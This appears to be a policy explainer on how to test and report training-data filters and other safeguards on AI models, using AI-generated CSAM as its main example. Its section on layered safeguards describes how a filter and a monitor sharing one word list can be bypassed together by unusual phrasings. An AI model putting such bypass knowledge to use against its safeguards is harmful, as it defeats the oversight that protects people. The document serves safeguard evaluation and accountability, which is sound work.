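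No accepted measure shows how much of the range of possible attacks a test has covered, because nobody can list every prompt, dataset and change to a model's weights. The number of attacks in a test also depends on how finely the testers divide them. The main evaluation of TAR covered 28 attacks, but 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two used the type of fine-tuning that worked best.

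An average score can hide attacks that work. Suppose that 26 of 28 attacks leave a model at 25%, the score from guessing, and the other two raise it to 60%. The average is only 27.5%, even though an attacker who picks either of those two methods recovers nearly all of the lost capability. Testers should group similar attacks and report the worst result in each group. They could also ask a team that hasn't seen their list to attack the model for a fixed time. If that team quickly finds a better attack, the list was too narrow. If it finds none, that is some evidence that the list covers what attackers with similar skills and resources would find. IAPS (2024), a think tank, proposed that official testing guidance include simulations of well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries.

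### How much difficulty is enough

At five seconds each, the dog company's 59 pictures would take about five minutes. That might deter a curious user, but Creţu and colleagues argue that developers can't assume that what deters an average user would also deter CSAM offenders, who already break the law and use sophisticated tools to obtain and share illegal material.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes a way to derive a threshold from the harm a developer is trying to prevent. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises the method, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues set out in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. Testers attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort it takes to bypass them. They then enter the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how much that effort would deter real misuse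 and how much risk remains.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a certain harmful output. Of these, 600 give up within an hour, 300 give up between the second and seventh days, and 100 keep going for months. A safeguard that raises the time needed from one minute to two hours stops 600 people. A further tenfold increase, to 20 hours, stops nobody else, but an increase to two weeks would stop 300 more. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for CSAM offenders, which is a serious weakness of the method.

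If one of the 100 persistent people shares the output or a way to get it, the other 900 no longer have to do the work. The threshold for such content should therefore depend on the most persistent group, not the average attacker.

A strong filter on a new model may prevent little total harm today, because offenders can already use older, unfiltered open-weight models. But filtering matters more as new models improve, and a company is still responsible for what its own product makes.

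Creţu and colleagues propose a time condition in which the developer chooses how long an attack must take. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose a short time, especially after seeing the results. Qi and colleagues mention ratings for safes as a template for limited claims. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but not that 15 minutes is enough for a jeweller. Testers could likewise certify what a filter withstood, and a regulator could set the minimum for each kind of content before testing begins. The AI Security Institute expects some developers to need stricter thresholds than others, so the regulator's figure should be a floor.

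### Judging a filter alongside other safeguards

Closed-weight services usually have several safeguards, so the value of a filter is the protection it adds to the others. Suppose another company's filter cuts the success rate for dogs from 80% to 8%, and its monitor blocks 90% of requests for dogs. If the two worked independently, the success rate with both would be 10% of 8%, or 0.8%.

But the monitor may block every plainly worded request and miss every unusual one. In that case, if the filtered model succeeds with 4% of the plain requests and 44% of the unusual ones, adding the monitor lowers the first rate to 0% and leaves the second at 44%.

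| | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 80% | 8% |
| Filtered model | 8% | 4.4% |

The filter cuts the success rate by 90% without the monitor, but only by about half with it. The final rate is more than five times what multiplying the separate effects would give. An attacker who noticed the pattern and sent only unusual requests would succeed 44% of the time.

This could happen if the filter and the monitor relied on the same list of words. If the list lacked a rare word for "dog", pictures captioned with that word would stay in the data, the model would learn to draw dogs from it, and the monitor would miss it too. IAPS warned about such common causes, which defeat several layers of defence at once. Safeguards can also strengthen each other, for example when a filter is combined with a monitor that closes accounts. Developers can find out which effect is larger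 by testing all four combinations in the table.

Two safeguards can also complement each other and still fail together. Filtering and circuit breaking did so when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. A developer could claim that the pair covers more kinds of attack than either one alone, but calling it "two layers of protection" would wrongly suggest that an attacker who gets past one safeguard still has to get past the other.

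The AI Security Institute notes that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, and that Clymer and colleagues therefore describe testing components separately and combining the results. This is reasonable if testers also run some attacks on the whole system to check the combined estimate.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives the most detailed advice on evidence. It recommends five steps:

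1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers and assumptions in mind.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit access and those that keep the others effective.
3. Document evidence that they work, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification that outsiders can criticise.

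The dog company's long statement would belong in the third step. It would still need a date for the next test and an argument that 59 pictures is enough. The guidance doesn't cover security against model theft, so the company would have to separately support its assumption that the weights stay private. Reassessment is less useful for an open-weight model, since a developer who discovers a better attack can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. The Institute said it expected to update this advice but doesn't appear to have published a newer version.

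The European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so many image models probably fall outside it. The code lists training-data filtering as an example of a safety measure. It asks signatories to make such measures robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how they release the model. Signatories report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

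Creţu and colleagues cite a 2024 report on synthetic content by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among the documents that support filtering as a measure against AI-generated CSAM. The report is an overview of technical methods and doesn't set a test for developers to pass. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* deals more directly with misuse, but the January 2025 version was a second draft for public comment.

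None of these documents sets a minimum recall for a filter, or a minimum number of queries or amount of fine-tuning that it must withstand. A company can therefore truthfully say that it follows official guidance even if its filter does very little.

### What developers publish and outsiders can check

Commercial developers publish little about their filters, and OpenAI's reference to "rigorous filtering" is typical. Developers of open-weight models also publish little about their tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading ones thoroughly test what their models can do once somebody removes the safeguards. It reports that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of its Llama models' dangerous abilities.

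Academic teams have been more open. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, training data, and both filtered and unfiltered models, so others can repeat the attacks or try new ones. The WMDP project shares its biology documents only with people who apply for access, which limits misuse but still lets researchers repeat that part of the work.

How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer gives them:

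- With access to a closed-weight service, they can count how often an attack succeeds. When it fails, they usually can't tell whether the filter, a refusal or a monitor stopped it.
- With the filtered model's weights alone, they can measure how quickly fine-tuning restores the ability but, as with Evo 2, not how much the filter contributed.
- With a random sample of the filtered data, they can estimate how many unwanted examples remain, without needing the model.
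- With private access to both matched models, they can check the comparison that supports a difficulty claim.

A developer that can't publish its data or its unfiltered model could let an independent auditor do the last two checks on site. The auditor should choose the sample and some of the attacks, because a developer that chooses both can avoid the weak points. If the harmful content is illegal, only authorised testers could test for it directly, and anyone else would have to use proxies.

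### Questions to ask about a claim

1. Does it say that the developer removed data, that the content is harder to get, or that the model can't produce it?
2. Which model does it cover, and can people download or fine-tune that model?
3. What did the filter remove, and how many examples remained?
4. What did the testers try to produce, and how does it differ from the content the developer wants to prevent?
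5. Which attacks did they try, how much time and computing did they spend, and did they repeat the attacks?
6. Who decided what counted as a success, and by what rule?
7. How did a matched unfiltered model do?
8. What was the worst result, and how uncertain is it?
9. Who decided how much difficulty was enough, and did they decide before seeing the results?
10. If other safeguards were active, how much did the filter add to them?
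11. Has anyone outside the company checked any of this?
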